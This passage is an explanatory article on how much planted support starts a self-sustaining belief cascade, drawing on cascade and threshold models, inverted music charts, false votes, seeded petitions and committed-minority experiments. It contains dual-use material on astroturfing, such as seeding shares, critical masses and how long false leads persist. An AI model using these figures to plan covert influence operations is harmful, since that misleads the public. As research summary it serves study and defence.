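# How much artificial seeding is needed to start a self-sustaining belief cascade

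## What a belief cascade is and how the models predict one

A belief cascade is a chain in which people come to believe a claim largely because others appear to believe it. Sociologists and economists have built mathematical models of these cascades since the 1970s, at first to explain riots, fads and the uptake of new products. Some cascades start by accident, while others begin when a company, state or political campaign plants messages, votes or supporters in the hope that real people will then spread the claim themselves. Astroturfing is organised activity disguised as spontaneous public support. An influence operation is an organised and at least partly covert effort to sway public debate.

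A seed is a person, account or post that an organiser places to start the spread of a message or behaviour. Organic spread comes from people the organiser does not control or pay. The handoff is the point after which the spread would continue if all seeding stopped, and a campaign can produce a great deal of organic spread without reaching it. The amount of seeding can be given as a count or as a seeding share, which is the number of seeds divided by the size of the group that could take up the message. A share means little unless the group is known, because the same 500 accounts are half of a forum with 1,000 members but less than 0.001% of a platform with 300 million.

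Accounts of successful campaigns often fail to distinguish three outcomes: people shared or discussed a message, people copied a behaviour, or people came to believe a claim. Sharing does not require belief, since people also pass on what amuses or angers them, and neither does copying. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes a 1969 street experiment in which the experimenters' helpers stood staring up at nothing and drew crowds who stared up as well. Any belief these passers-by formed about the sky was probably vague. The models below differ in which of the three outcomes they describe, which is one reason their answers differ so much.

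### Simple contagion and the reproduction number

In simple contagion, a single contact can be enough to pass something on, as with gossip or measles. Models of it depend on the reproduction number R, the average number of new people each new spreader brings in. S seeds bring in S × R people, who bring in S × R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the generations shrink and total S/(1 − R) people, including the seeds. So 10,000 seeds lead to a total of 20,000 people at R = 0.5 and 100,000 at R = 0.9. Each generation replaces itself on average only when R is 1 or more. The spread can then continue without new seeds until too few people are left to reach.

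When R is below 1, the cascade does not become self-sustaining, though this can take many generations to show. With 10,000 seeds and R = 0.5, the tenth generation after the seeds has about ten people. With R = 0.9, the decline to ten takes 66 generations, and more than 1,000 real people still join in the twentieth. An observer at that stage could easily think the message had taken off.

A chain that dies out may still be good enough for an advertiser. In *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, Watts and Peretti (2007) pointed out that a disease outbreak usually starts from one case and has to exceed R = 1 to spread far, whereas a company can pay for hundreds of thousands of initial cases. They called this "big-seed marketing". Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) posted a longer version of the article under the same title, with figures for several real campaigns. Most of these campaigns used software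 that traced who had forwarded a message to whom.

| Campaign | Seeds | Total reached | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater, a detergent | 960,954 | 1,001,633 | 0.041 |
| Tom's Petition, for gun control | 22,582 | 54,172 | 0.583 |
| Oxygen Network's appeal after Hurricane Katrina | 7,064 | 30,608 | 0.769 |
| Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post | 30,175 | 218,844 | 0.862 |

None of these campaigns sustained itself. The Katrina appeal, in which the television channel gave a dollar for every participant, lasted 17 generations counting the seeds, and came closest to replacing itself when 2,403 people brought in 2,374. The detergent figures also show that a constant R is a simplification. People on the company's mailing lists brought in about 0.04 others each, while the people they brought in recruited 0.14 each, presumably because someone who follows a friend's link is a better prospect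 than someone who receives a mass mailing. The advertising figures need more caution because one advertisement out of seven, with an R of 0.97, accounts for about three quarters of the extra views, and those views came from free press coverage as well as sharing. All of these numbers count clicks and sign-ups and don't measure what anyone believed about guns or cold-water washing.

A success that looks organic can also have started from a large seed. As Watts and colleagues note, a television campaign costing millions of dollars sent many visitors to Burger King's "subservient chicken" website, even though the site became a standard example of a joke that spread by itself. Outsiders can't calculate its R because they don't know how many visitors came from the campaign.

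Ordinary online content spreads much less than these campaigns did. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) traced adoption from person to person in seven settings, including news links and videos on Twitter, a Facebook application, an online game and a paid telephone service with 1.8 million buyers. It counted only deliberate acts, such as posting the link or buying the service. Across the settings, between 73% and 96% of cascades consisted of the first person alone, and fewer than 4% went further than one step. The average cascade had between 1.1 and 1.4 members, which gives an R of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in the formula above with S = 1. At that rate, 10,000 seeds produce a total of 11,000 to 14,000 adopters, including the seeds themselves.

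Averages could hide a few enormous epidemics. Most jumps of influenza from birds to humans lead nowhere, for example, but one led to the 1918 pandemic. Goel and colleagues looked for this pattern and instead found that between 94% and 99% of all adoptions took place at a seed or one step away. For four of the seven settings, they had to infer who influenced whom from the order in which contacts adopted. This tends to overstate influence, because friends often like the same things anyway. Sharing through channels they could not see would lead them to understate it, though they thought this effect was small. They also cite an exception, an internet chain letter that seems to have travelled for hundreds of generations over more than ten years.

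A larger dataset did contain big cascades. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) followed about a billion postings of news, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 members, and about one in 4,000 reached 100. To see how the large ones grew, the researchers measured the average distance between any two adopters along the chain of reposts. That distance is close to 2 when everybody reposts from one famous account, and much longer when the item spreads from person to person. For pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was below 3. Petitions, which few celebrities post, had medians between 7 and 8. Large cascades mostly came from one account with a very large audience. The data predate the time when recommendation algorithms chose much of what Twitter users saw,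 so the exact rates may no longer hold. They are still a reason not to start by assuming that a few seeds will normally set off a long chain.

### Information cascades: when two choices are enough

Counting forwarded messages doesn't explain why people believe them. Two 1992 papers offered an explanation, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both, people choose one after another. Each person has some private information and sees what earlier people chose, but not what they knew.

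In the simplest version, set out by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint, which is right with a probability p somewhat above one half, and then adopts or rejects the product. Ann goes first and has only her hint, so she follows it. Bob can therefore infer her hint from her choice. If she adopted and his own hint is also favourable, he adopts. If his is unfavourable, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. If both have adopted, Carol knows that Ann had a favourable hint and that Bob probably did. Together these outweigh one unfavourable hint of her own, so she adopts regardless of her hint.

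Information stops accumulating at this point because Carol's choice reveals nothing about her hint. The next person is in the same position and adopts too, as does everyone after that. In such an information cascade, people do best, given what they can see, by ignoring their own hints. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel and the process starts again with Carol. In general, a cascade begins as soon as the numbers of adoptions and rejections differ by two, which must eventually happen. Even when hints are barely better than chance, the probability that a cascade has begun after two people is 75%.

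If each hint is right with probability p, the crowd settles on the right choice with probability p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), which is about 75% when hints are right 70% of the time. A bad product therefore has about a one in four chance of universal adoption without any manipulation. If an organiser plants the first choice, Bob assumes it reflects a real hint, and the bad product's chance rises to about 74%. If the organiser plants the first two choices, universal adoption is certain. Two seeds are enough whether the crowd is 100 people or 100 million. One may be enough if others believe that person is slightly better informed than they are, because then even Bob has reason to defer.

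Of these models, this one is the closest to a true belief cascade, because Carol concludes that the product is more likely good than bad despite her unfavourable hint, rather than going along out of politeness or fear. She is not very sure of her conclusion, and neither is anyone after her.

The chain breaks easily for the same reason. Suppose a million people have adopted, and then one unfavourable hint, no more accurate than any single person's, becomes public. It cancels Ann's choice. The million later adoptions count for nothing because those people followed automatically. That leaves Bob's choice, which counts for less than a full hint because he may have tossed a coin. The next person's own hint now outweighs the evidence from the crowd, so that person follows it, and a new cascade can then form in either direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile in this sense. Even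 the possibility that the facts have changed since Ann chose can be enough to make people rely on their own judgement again.

All this assumes that people take planted choices for honest ones. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) models what happens when people know that some choices may be fake. Each person has a known probability of being fake, and fakes always adopt. A rejection is therefore always honest, while an adoption is weaker evidence than it would be without fakes. If hints are right 70% of the time, the paper's formula implies that two adoptions at the start still set off a cascade when the fake share is below about 31%. Above 31% it takes three adoptions, and above about 48% at least four. As the share approaches 100%, an adoption carries almost no information and the number needed grows without limit.

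A small share of fakes can make a false cascade less likely. An adoption followed by a rejection cancels out when nobody suspects fakes, but leans towards rejection once people allow for some. Suppose the product is bad, hints are right 70% of the time, and undecided people follow their own hint instead of tossing a coin. The chance of a false cascade is then 15.5% with no fakes and about 13.8% when fakes are possible but very rare. Poojary and Berry prove that a dip like this always occurs at low fake shares, and that the chance drops again each time the share crosses a level at which people demand one more adoption. In their model, though, fakes appear at random places in the queue. An organiser who can take the first two places avoids most of the problem, because moderate suspicion does not raise the number of opening choices needed.

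The result also requires that people see others' choices but not their reasons. If Ann and Bob told everyone what they knew, and so did everyone after them, the group would eventually settle on the truth. The choice must also be coarse, as it is in buying, voting or pressing a share button. When people can respond in fine gradations, each response usually reveals a little of the private information behind it, and learning continues. Field evidence suggests that the basic mechanism is real. The review cites patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who followed other people's wrong choices against their own information.

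### Thresholds: when people wait for numbers

Carol follows others because their choices are evidence. People also follow because the number of others acting changes the consequences of acting, and in that case two seeds may have no effect. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is the standard treatment. A person's threshold is the number or share of others they must see adopt before they adopt too. Granovetter's main example was joining a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also listed strikes, votes, birth control and leaving a dull lecture. He included rumours because some people need to hear one from several others before they believe it enough to repeat it.

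In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Adding one planted rioter to the second crowd would make everyone riot, because two rioters are enough to bring in both people with threshold 2, and the rest then join in turn.

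Granovetter put this into one equation. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r. He then applied the equation to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 out of 100. It predicts that the riot will settle at about four people if the standard deviation of the thresholds is 12, and at practically everyone if it is 13. No survey of a real crowd could measure attitudes that finely. So the model explains why small pushes sometimes have vast effects, but it is little help in predicting which ones will.

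*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network where each person sees a limited number of contacts rather than everyone, and adopts a belief once a certain fraction of those contacts have. A single seed can spread the belief only if at least one of its contacts will adopt after seeing one adopter. Watts called such people vulnerable. With a threshold of 18%, anyone with five or fewer contacts is vulnerable, because one adopter in five is 20%, while someone with six contacts needs to see two adopters.

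A single seed can set off a network-wide cascade only if the vulnerable people are sufficiently connected to one another. Watts's condition for this is that the sum of k(k − 1)ρ(k)p(k) over all values of k must exceed z, where p(k) is the share of people with k contacts, ρ(k) is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing the sum by z gives the average number of other contacts to whom the behaviour can pass from the person at the end of a random link, counting zero if that person is not vulnerable. The condition requires this average, which is the reproduction number calculated for early adopters only, to exceed 1.

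When everyone has the 18% threshold and links form at random, the condition holds if people have between about one and six contacts on average. With fewer contacts, the network splits into disconnected groups, and with more, nearly everybody has too many contacts who have not adopted for one adopter to matter. Watts ran simulations with up to 10,000 people and one seed each, and near the upper limit most seeds had hardly any effect. In one set of 1,000 trials, only one seed started a large cascade, and it looked no different from the other 999. That cascade spread through practically the whole network, because once all the vulnerable people had adopted, the rest had several adopters among their contacts.

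Outside these limits, a few seeds cannot start a large cascade. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades occur at any threshold if there are enough seeds. The number required then rises in proportion to the size of the network, so the seeding a campaign needs has to be stated as a share of the network rather than a fixed number.

In a 2007 paper, the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy introduced the term complex contagion for spread in which most people need to see several others adopt first. Centola's *Complex contagions* lists the reasons people hold out. A messaging service is useless until one's friends are on it. An unusual opinion or style of dress may bring disapproval. A costly diet may not work, and several satisfied users are better evidence than one. Joining a protest takes a shared excitement that one person cannot create alone. When such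 reasons apply, a single acquaintance in a distant part of the network is not enough to spread the behaviour, though the same tie would be ideal for spreading gossip. The behaviour needs what Centola calls a wide bridge, which is several ties linking the same two clusters of people.

The contrast appears within a single platform. In March 2013 nearly three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to a red and pink equals sign within a week to support same-sex marriage. Two Facebook researchers, Bogdan State and Lada Adamic, compared this with the sharing of popular photographs. People typically shared a photograph after one contact had done so, but most changed their profile picture only after seeing several friends do it. Both acts took seconds, but the new profile picture announced a position that some of the user's friends were likely to oppose.

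People who have not adopted therefore influence whether others do. Someone with 20 contacts, three of whom have adopted, also sees 17 who have not. Centola infers that celebrities can block the spread of contentious behaviour, because they have so many contacts to watch, and that such behaviour tends to spread inwards from less connected people. This is compatible with the finding that big Twitter cascades depend on big accounts, because the Twitter data count reposts of links, most of which put nobody's reputation at risk. Centola allows that enough believing contacts may persuade someone of a rumour, however many others stay silent. If so, a false claim faces less resistance than a new habit would.

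### Critical mass: a worked example

Critical mass is the smallest share of a group that must be seeded to tip the whole group. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a group can have several resting points, and Granovetter asked which one it would reach if it started from zero. Adding one term to Granovetter's equation accounts for seeds.

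Let s be the seeding share. The seeds adopt and never waver. Of the remaining members, a fraction F(x) adopt when they see a fraction x of the whole group adopting. If x is adoption in one round, adoption in the next is

s + (1 − s)F(x).

This example uses the S-shaped response curve F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, chosen for convenience and not fitted to any data. When 10% of the group have adopted the belief, 2.8% of ordinary members are willing to join. That share rises to 50% when half the group have adopted it, and to about 97% when 90% have. The average threshold is one half.

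Adoption stops changing when the formula's output equals its input. Full adoption always meets this condition. Any other stopping point must satisfy 2(1 − s)x² − (1 − s)x + s = 0, which has real solutions only if s is 1/9 or less. Above that value, full adoption is the only stopping point, so the critical share is 1/9, or about 11.1% of the group.

With 10% seeding, adoption rises slowly to about 17% and stays there, so ten planted believers in every hundred people win over fewer than seven others. Seeding 12% is only just enough to prevent a stall, so adoption still grows very slowly at first, from 12% in the first round to 15% in the second and 25% in the tenth. It passes 50% in round 26 and 99% in round 32, but for most of that time the campaign looks much like one that has failed.

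If the seeds begin to respond like everyone else, the resting points become zero, one half and full adoption. The one at one half is unstable, so a group just below it slides back to zero and a group just above it climbs to full adoption. If the organiser withdraws the seeds in round 20, when about 35% are adopting, adoption falls back to zero. After round 26, the group reaches full adoption with or without the seeds. The handoff in this group is therefore at one half adoption, far above the 11% of seeds needed to get there, and the seeds have to hold out until then.

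A group shows hysteresis when it stays in a state after the pressure that caused it is gone. The term comes from physics, and researchers have recently applied it to groups of AI agents as well. Hysteresis makes undoing a cascade a different task from preventing one. Removing every seed from the tipped group leaves adoption at 100%. To lower it, an opponent would need people who refuse to adopt whatever the others do. Because this curve is symmetrical, those people would also have to exceed one ninth of the group. An information cascade, by contrast, can collapse after one public contrary signal. The kind of cascade depends on why people joined. Those who took the crowd's choice as evidence will reconsider when better evidence arrives, while those who joined because everyone else had will stay in because the others have.

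### From two people to a quarter of the group

The critical share of 1/9 applies only to that curve. If thresholds are spread evenly from zero to one, as in Granovetter's first crowd, the average is still one half, but any seeding share above zero eventually tips everybody. If every member has a threshold of exactly one half, the organiser needs to seed half the group. Knowing the average threshold, which is roughly what an opinion poll would measure, therefore barely narrows down the critical share. That share depends on how many people are willing to join early and whether there is a gap between their thresholds and the next ones up.

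A quarter falls well inside that range. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, committed minorities, members who push one option and never change their minds, overturned an established convention once they made up about a quarter of the group. The other members were used to the old convention and lost money when they used a different one from their partner, so a couple of dissenters gave them no reason to switch. The people who chose after Ann and Bob had no habit to break, lost nothing by choosing differently from others, had very little information and could see every earlier choice. Under those conditions, two choices are strong evidence. Most real audiences fall somewhere between these two cases. They have some prior opinion, see part of what others do and suspect that some of it may be fake. Nobody has measured their thresholds before a campaign begins.

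## False popularity: inverted music charts and planted votes

Researchers can test how people respond to a crowd by changing how popular something looks. The best-known experiments used Music Lab, an online music market that sociologists at Columbia University built for them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

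The site assigned visitors at random to one of nine groups. Those in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Those in the other eight groups, called worlds, also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and received the same mix of people, so the eight worlds were eight runs of the same process. A song's share of downloads in the independent group measured its quality, meaning how much this audience liked it when nobody influenced them.

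The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world in each run. In the first run, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, songs in the worlds appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the sorted list made it more unequal still. On the Gini scale, where 0 means all songs do equally well and 1 is the maximum inequality, the worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the sorted list. Success also became harder to predict, since a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

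The early leads in these worlds came from whoever happened to arrive first, and later visitors saw true counts with no planted votes. The counts mainly changed which songs people tried. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, calculated that visitors who saw the sorted list had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle. With the grid, the chances were about 20% and 7%. They also repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality was about the same, but some of the winning songs were different. An acoustic ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

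### The inverted chart

*Leading the Herd Astray*, which the same two researchers published in 2008, tested what happens when the counts are false, using 12,207 people and the same 48 songs. After a start-up period with true counts, the researchers inverted the chart in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. From then on, the site added real downloads to the false totals.

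For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, as inflated counts drew extra downloads and deflated counts reduced them. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart as a whole did not last. Visitors to the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total than visitors who saw true counts, presumably because the chart led them to music they liked less.

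The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and drew a different conclusion. The inversion had swapped the download counts of 24 pairs of songs, putting the worse song ahead in 20 of them. In both worlds, the worse song's lead then shrank in all 20 pairs. Among the second half of visitors, the best song already got more downloads than the worst, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other, even though it had started at the bottom of a page that people had to scroll down.

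Both accounts can be true because they use different tests. Suppose a false count credits the weaker of two songs with 90 of the pair's first 100 downloads. The song then gets 60 of the next 100, when it would have got 30 without the false count. Its popularity has partly become real, because its share of new downloads has doubled. But its share of the pair's total count has fallen from 90% to 75%. Whether an organiser should call this a success depends on how long the effect has to last.

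How quickly a false lead fades depends partly on how many alternatives people try. Music Lab visitors had to listen to a song before they could download it, so many people heard a bad song at the top of the chart but could then decide not to download it. A good song at the bottom could begin to recover after only a few curious people listened to it. The gap in appeal also matters, because listeners who like two songs about equally have little reason to go against the chart. In the 2009 repeat, participants in the worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier sorted version, and success was more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspected that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed.

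The researchers disagree about what longer experiments would have shown. Salganik and Watts judged that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end of the original runs. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and found that the ranking moved closer to the quality ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the later half, he put the average rank correlation with quality at about 0.78 for the grid, where popularity did not affect a song's position, and about 0.66 for the sorted list, where it did. The grid figure is practically what would be expected if people had ignored the counts, while the list figure is below the expected 0.75. So the correction looks nearly complete for the grid but less complete for the list. The two sides also measure different things, since a song can keep its rightful rank in every world while its market share varies widely.

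### One planted vote

The smallest possible seed is a single vote. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with an unnamed news site where readers voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments one false vote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received a false upvote, 1,942 received a false downvote and 95,290 were left alone.

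According to MIT News, a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely than an untouched comment to get an upvote from its next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False downvotes led to more downvotes, but also to extra upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and the two effects cancelled out. The herding after upvotes appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun", and nobody has convincingly explained why. Duncan Watts, the network researcher behind Music Lab and the cascade model, asked whether the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes was peculiar to a site where people were generally positive.

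An experiment on Reddit, a far larger site, gave different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger cast random votes on a sample of 93,019 posts and, in a separate trial, 96,486 comments between September 2013 and January 2014. About a third of each sample received no vote. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

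| One false vote on Reddit | Change in average final score |
|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.0% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.2% |
| Upvote on a comment | no clear change |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% |

Readers on Reddit did not vote downvoted comments back up, most likely because Reddit orders content differently from the site in the 2013 experiment. That site sorted comments by time, so a false vote changed only the number that readers saw next to the comment. Reddit uses votes to decide what people see. An upvote moves a new post to where more people will find it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. A downvote can push a comment out of the 200 that a long discussion shows by default, where nobody is likely to see it and correct the score. Glenski and Weninger favour this explanation but could not test it on comments because they had not recorded each comment's position.

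A few huge successes account for much of the average gain in posts' scores. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, whatever vote they had received. A false upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, but the chance was very small to begin with. An organiser with one post and one false vote should expect nothing to happen, while someone with thousands of posts could expect a few additional hits but couldn't predict which ones.

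### Early gifts and larger gifts

Voting takes no money and little effort. In 2014 van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil published four field experiments that included more demanding forms of support. They gave donations to half of a sample of 200 unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, "very helpful" ratings to some of 305 new product reviews on Epinions, awards to some of 521 highly active Wikipedia editors, and a dozen signatures each to half of a sample of 200 new petitions on Change.org. According to Healy (2014), a sociologist's summary of the paper, 70% of the Kickstarter projects given a donation attracted further donors, compared with 39% of those without. Editors given an award later received more from other editors, and the rated reviews also gained further ratings. The petitions gained least, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

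Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) followed up the petition result with a larger experiment in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 petitions about economic inequality on Change.org and immediately gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from 60 volunteers who supported the cause. These numbers were too low to get a petition onto the site's list of popular petitions, so any effect had to come from people seeing the signature count. Excluding people who signed more than one of the petitions, the petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 further signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81.

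| What the researchers planted | Later support with the seed | Later support in the comparison group | Extra real acts per planted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Kickstarter donation | 2.49 donations | 1.11 donations | 1.4 |
| One Epinions rating | 14.9 positive ratings | 11.4 positive ratings | 3.5 |
| 12 signatures, 2014 | 2.32 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 0.05 |
| 59 signatures instead of 5, 2016 | 0.81 signatures | 0.47 signatures | 0.006 |

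The last line means it took about 150 planted signatures to produce one real one. Van de Rijt describes a similar result from a laboratory study of petitions by Helen Margetts and colleagues. Of the people told that a petition had more than a million signatures, 67% were willing to sign, compared with 62% of those told it had fewer than 100.

The Kickstarter figure is much higher, perhaps partly because the planted donation was the first. A project with no donors may look like one that others have considered and rejected, whereas every petition in the 2016 experiment had at least five signatures. A further Kickstarter trial supports this explanation. Later donors gave to 32% of projects that received no planted gift, 74% of those that received 1% of their funding goal from one donor, and 87% of those that received 4% from four donors. The first planted donor added 42 percentage points, and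 the next three added a total of 13, an increase that could be due to chance. As van de Rijt notes, the gifts also did not detectably increase the number of projects that reached their goal. On Epinions, four planted ratings brought in slightly fewer real ones than a single planted rating did.

Larger gifts therefore brought less than proportionate returns, at least over this small range. But the advantage from a gift lasted throughout the weeks of observation. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, a 2025 paper, reports that the 2014 gifts multiplied later success by a factor that stayed mostly stable. The absolute gap between projects with and without gifts kept widening, but not at an increasing rate, as it would in a runaway cascade.

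### When a false lead decays

Suppose an organiser makes the worse of two options look more popular. To test whether the lead will last, Van de Rijt compares the worse option's share of earlier choices with the probability that the next person chooses it. The lead holds or grows only if that probability is at least as high as the share. The same comparison determines whether adoption grows in the critical-mass model.

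In his illustration, 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but 95% of the choices on display are for it. If people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of the next group choose it. Once that group is as large as the planted one, the worse option's share of the display falls to 75%. Halfway between 15% and 75% is 45%, so most newcomers now choose the better option, and the worse option's lead keeps shrinking.

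A planted lead lasts longer when people give more weight to the crowd. If w is that weight and n is the total number of choices so far, including planted ones, the excess over the natural 15% shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power w − 1. When w is 0.5, the options draw level after about four real choices for every planted one. When w is 0.9, it takes about 3,900 real choices for every planted one. Doubling the number of seeds doubles the number of real choices needed to remove the lead, but no number of seeds makes it permanent while people give any weight to their own taste in this way. A permanent lead requires a steeper response, in which a majority of a certain size produces an even larger majority among newcomers.

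Information-cascade theory predicts that everybody will follow the first two matching choices, but laboratory subjects followed the crowd less consistently. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and colleagues, people had to guess which of two urns was in use after drawing one coloured ball and seeing all earlier guesses, and they earned money for being right. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next ones were wrong too. When about 64% were wrong, 57% of the next ones were. Following the crowd led to many mistakes, but new guesses were wrong less often than earlier ones, so wrong majorities tended to shrink.

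Van de Rijt found the same shortfall in six earlier sets of experiments, including Music Lab and the Kickstarter gifts, but some of the comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. When the favoured option started with 100% of the choices, as in comparisons of four donations with none, its lead would have counted as lasting only if everyone who came later had also chosen it. Comparisons that start from a smaller lead are more informative. Compared with one-donor projects, Kickstarter projects with four planted donors started with 80% of the donations and received 66% of the later ones.

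Earlier experiments were too short to show whether a false lead lasts, so a longer one was run with 5,068 paid online participants. They answered seven two-choice questions on subjects such as wallpaper, modern art, fictional election candidates and a visual puzzle. Between 31% and 41% of a control group chose the less popular answer. Most other participants saw counts that had been falsely started at 100 to 138 for that answer and 7 to 9 for the other, giving it about 93% of the total. About half of the first 100 people chose it, and somewhat fewer of the next 100 did. By the end, the answer the control group preferred led on all seven questions. These results suggest that it would take several hundred real choices to cancel a false lead of about 110, which is long enough to help an organiser who needs the lead only until an election or a product launch.

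A smaller group in the same experiment saw only what others passed on to them. For each newcomer, the software picked two earlier participants at random. If both had chosen the same answer, the software recorded that answer automatically; otherwise, the newcomer could pick either. With the false lead at 93%, about 87% of newcomers had no choice. If x is the current share of the worse answer and p is the probability that people choose it when they can see both, the expected share among newcomers differs from x by x(1 − x)(2p − 1). The expected share of the worse answer therefore rises whenever p is above one half, even if most people would reject it without the popularity counts.

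False leads locked in on two of the seven questions. Participants who could choose picked the worse election candidate 54% of the time and the worse environmental proposal 55% of the time, compared with 40% and 31% in the control group, and the better answers were on their way to disappearing. The group had only 550 people, so the true election figure could easily be half or slightly less. The other five false leads did not lock in even under these conditions. Still, the result fits the evidence from Reddit and the sorted music chart, where popularity also determined what people saw. A planted vote can do more when it moves a post up a trending list than when it only changes the vote count.

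### What votes and downloads reveal about belief

Music Lab suggests that false popularity affects whether people listen to a song much more than what they think of it. In the sorted version, visitors who could see the counts downloaded a song after 40% of their listens, compared with 38% in the independent group. Their average rating was 3.31 stars, compared with 3.22 in the independent group. These small differences may be partly due to the counts leading people to better songs.

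The 2013 vote experiment offers some evidence that judgements changed as well. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers tracked the same users over time, so they could check whether false votes merely drew in more people who usually vote up, and found little sign of this. False votes attracted more voting in general, but users also cast a larger proportion of upvotes than they otherwise would have. Taylor calls this opinion change, but users can change their opinion about whether a comment deserves approval without believing its claims.

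People can also say something false without believing it. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, subjects compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of Asch's helpers give the same plainly wrong answer. The subjects repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. One dissenter among seven or eight people is weak evidence about the length of a line, so many of the wrong answers probably came from subjects who were going along with the group rather than doubting their eyes.

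A wine tasting by Robb Willer and colleagues came closer to measuring private judgement, although participants still had to give a rating. They tasted three glasses after seeing false ratings attributed to four earlier tasters. Two glasses held the same wine, and 66% of participants preferred the one with the better ratings (counting ties as half). The third held the same wine mixed with vinegar. The false ratings placed it above one of the untainted glasses, but only 17% of participants agreed.

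## Committed minorities in groups of people and of language models

A false lead tends to fade when people have tastes of their own. It may last longer when they have no preference between two options and only want to match everyone else, as with driving on the left or the right. The seeds then have to overcome a habit. A single planted vote does little to change it, so they have to push the alternative repeatedly, as a committed minority does.

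### The face-naming experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how large such a minority has to be. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw the same photograph of a face throughout. The software repeatedly picked two members at random, and both typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but they weren't told who the partner was or which names were popular in the group as a whole.

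Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates typed nothing before that, except in two of the five trials, where they helped the group settle. Once the group had settled, the confederates all began typing the same new name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended.

Each trial compared two groups of the same size, one with less than 25% confederates and the other with 25% or more. In the five groups below 25%, an average of 6% of ordinary members used the new name in the final round, and people who tried it kept going back to the old one. In each of the other five, a majority adopted the new name. Between 72% and 100% of ordinary members used it where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, and all of them did where confederates made up 31%. In one trial, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

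Ten groups are too few to locate the threshold exactly. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold for these groups could lie anywhere in between. But the researchers had calculated the 25% tipping point in advance, using earlier experiments on the same website to estimate how players choose.

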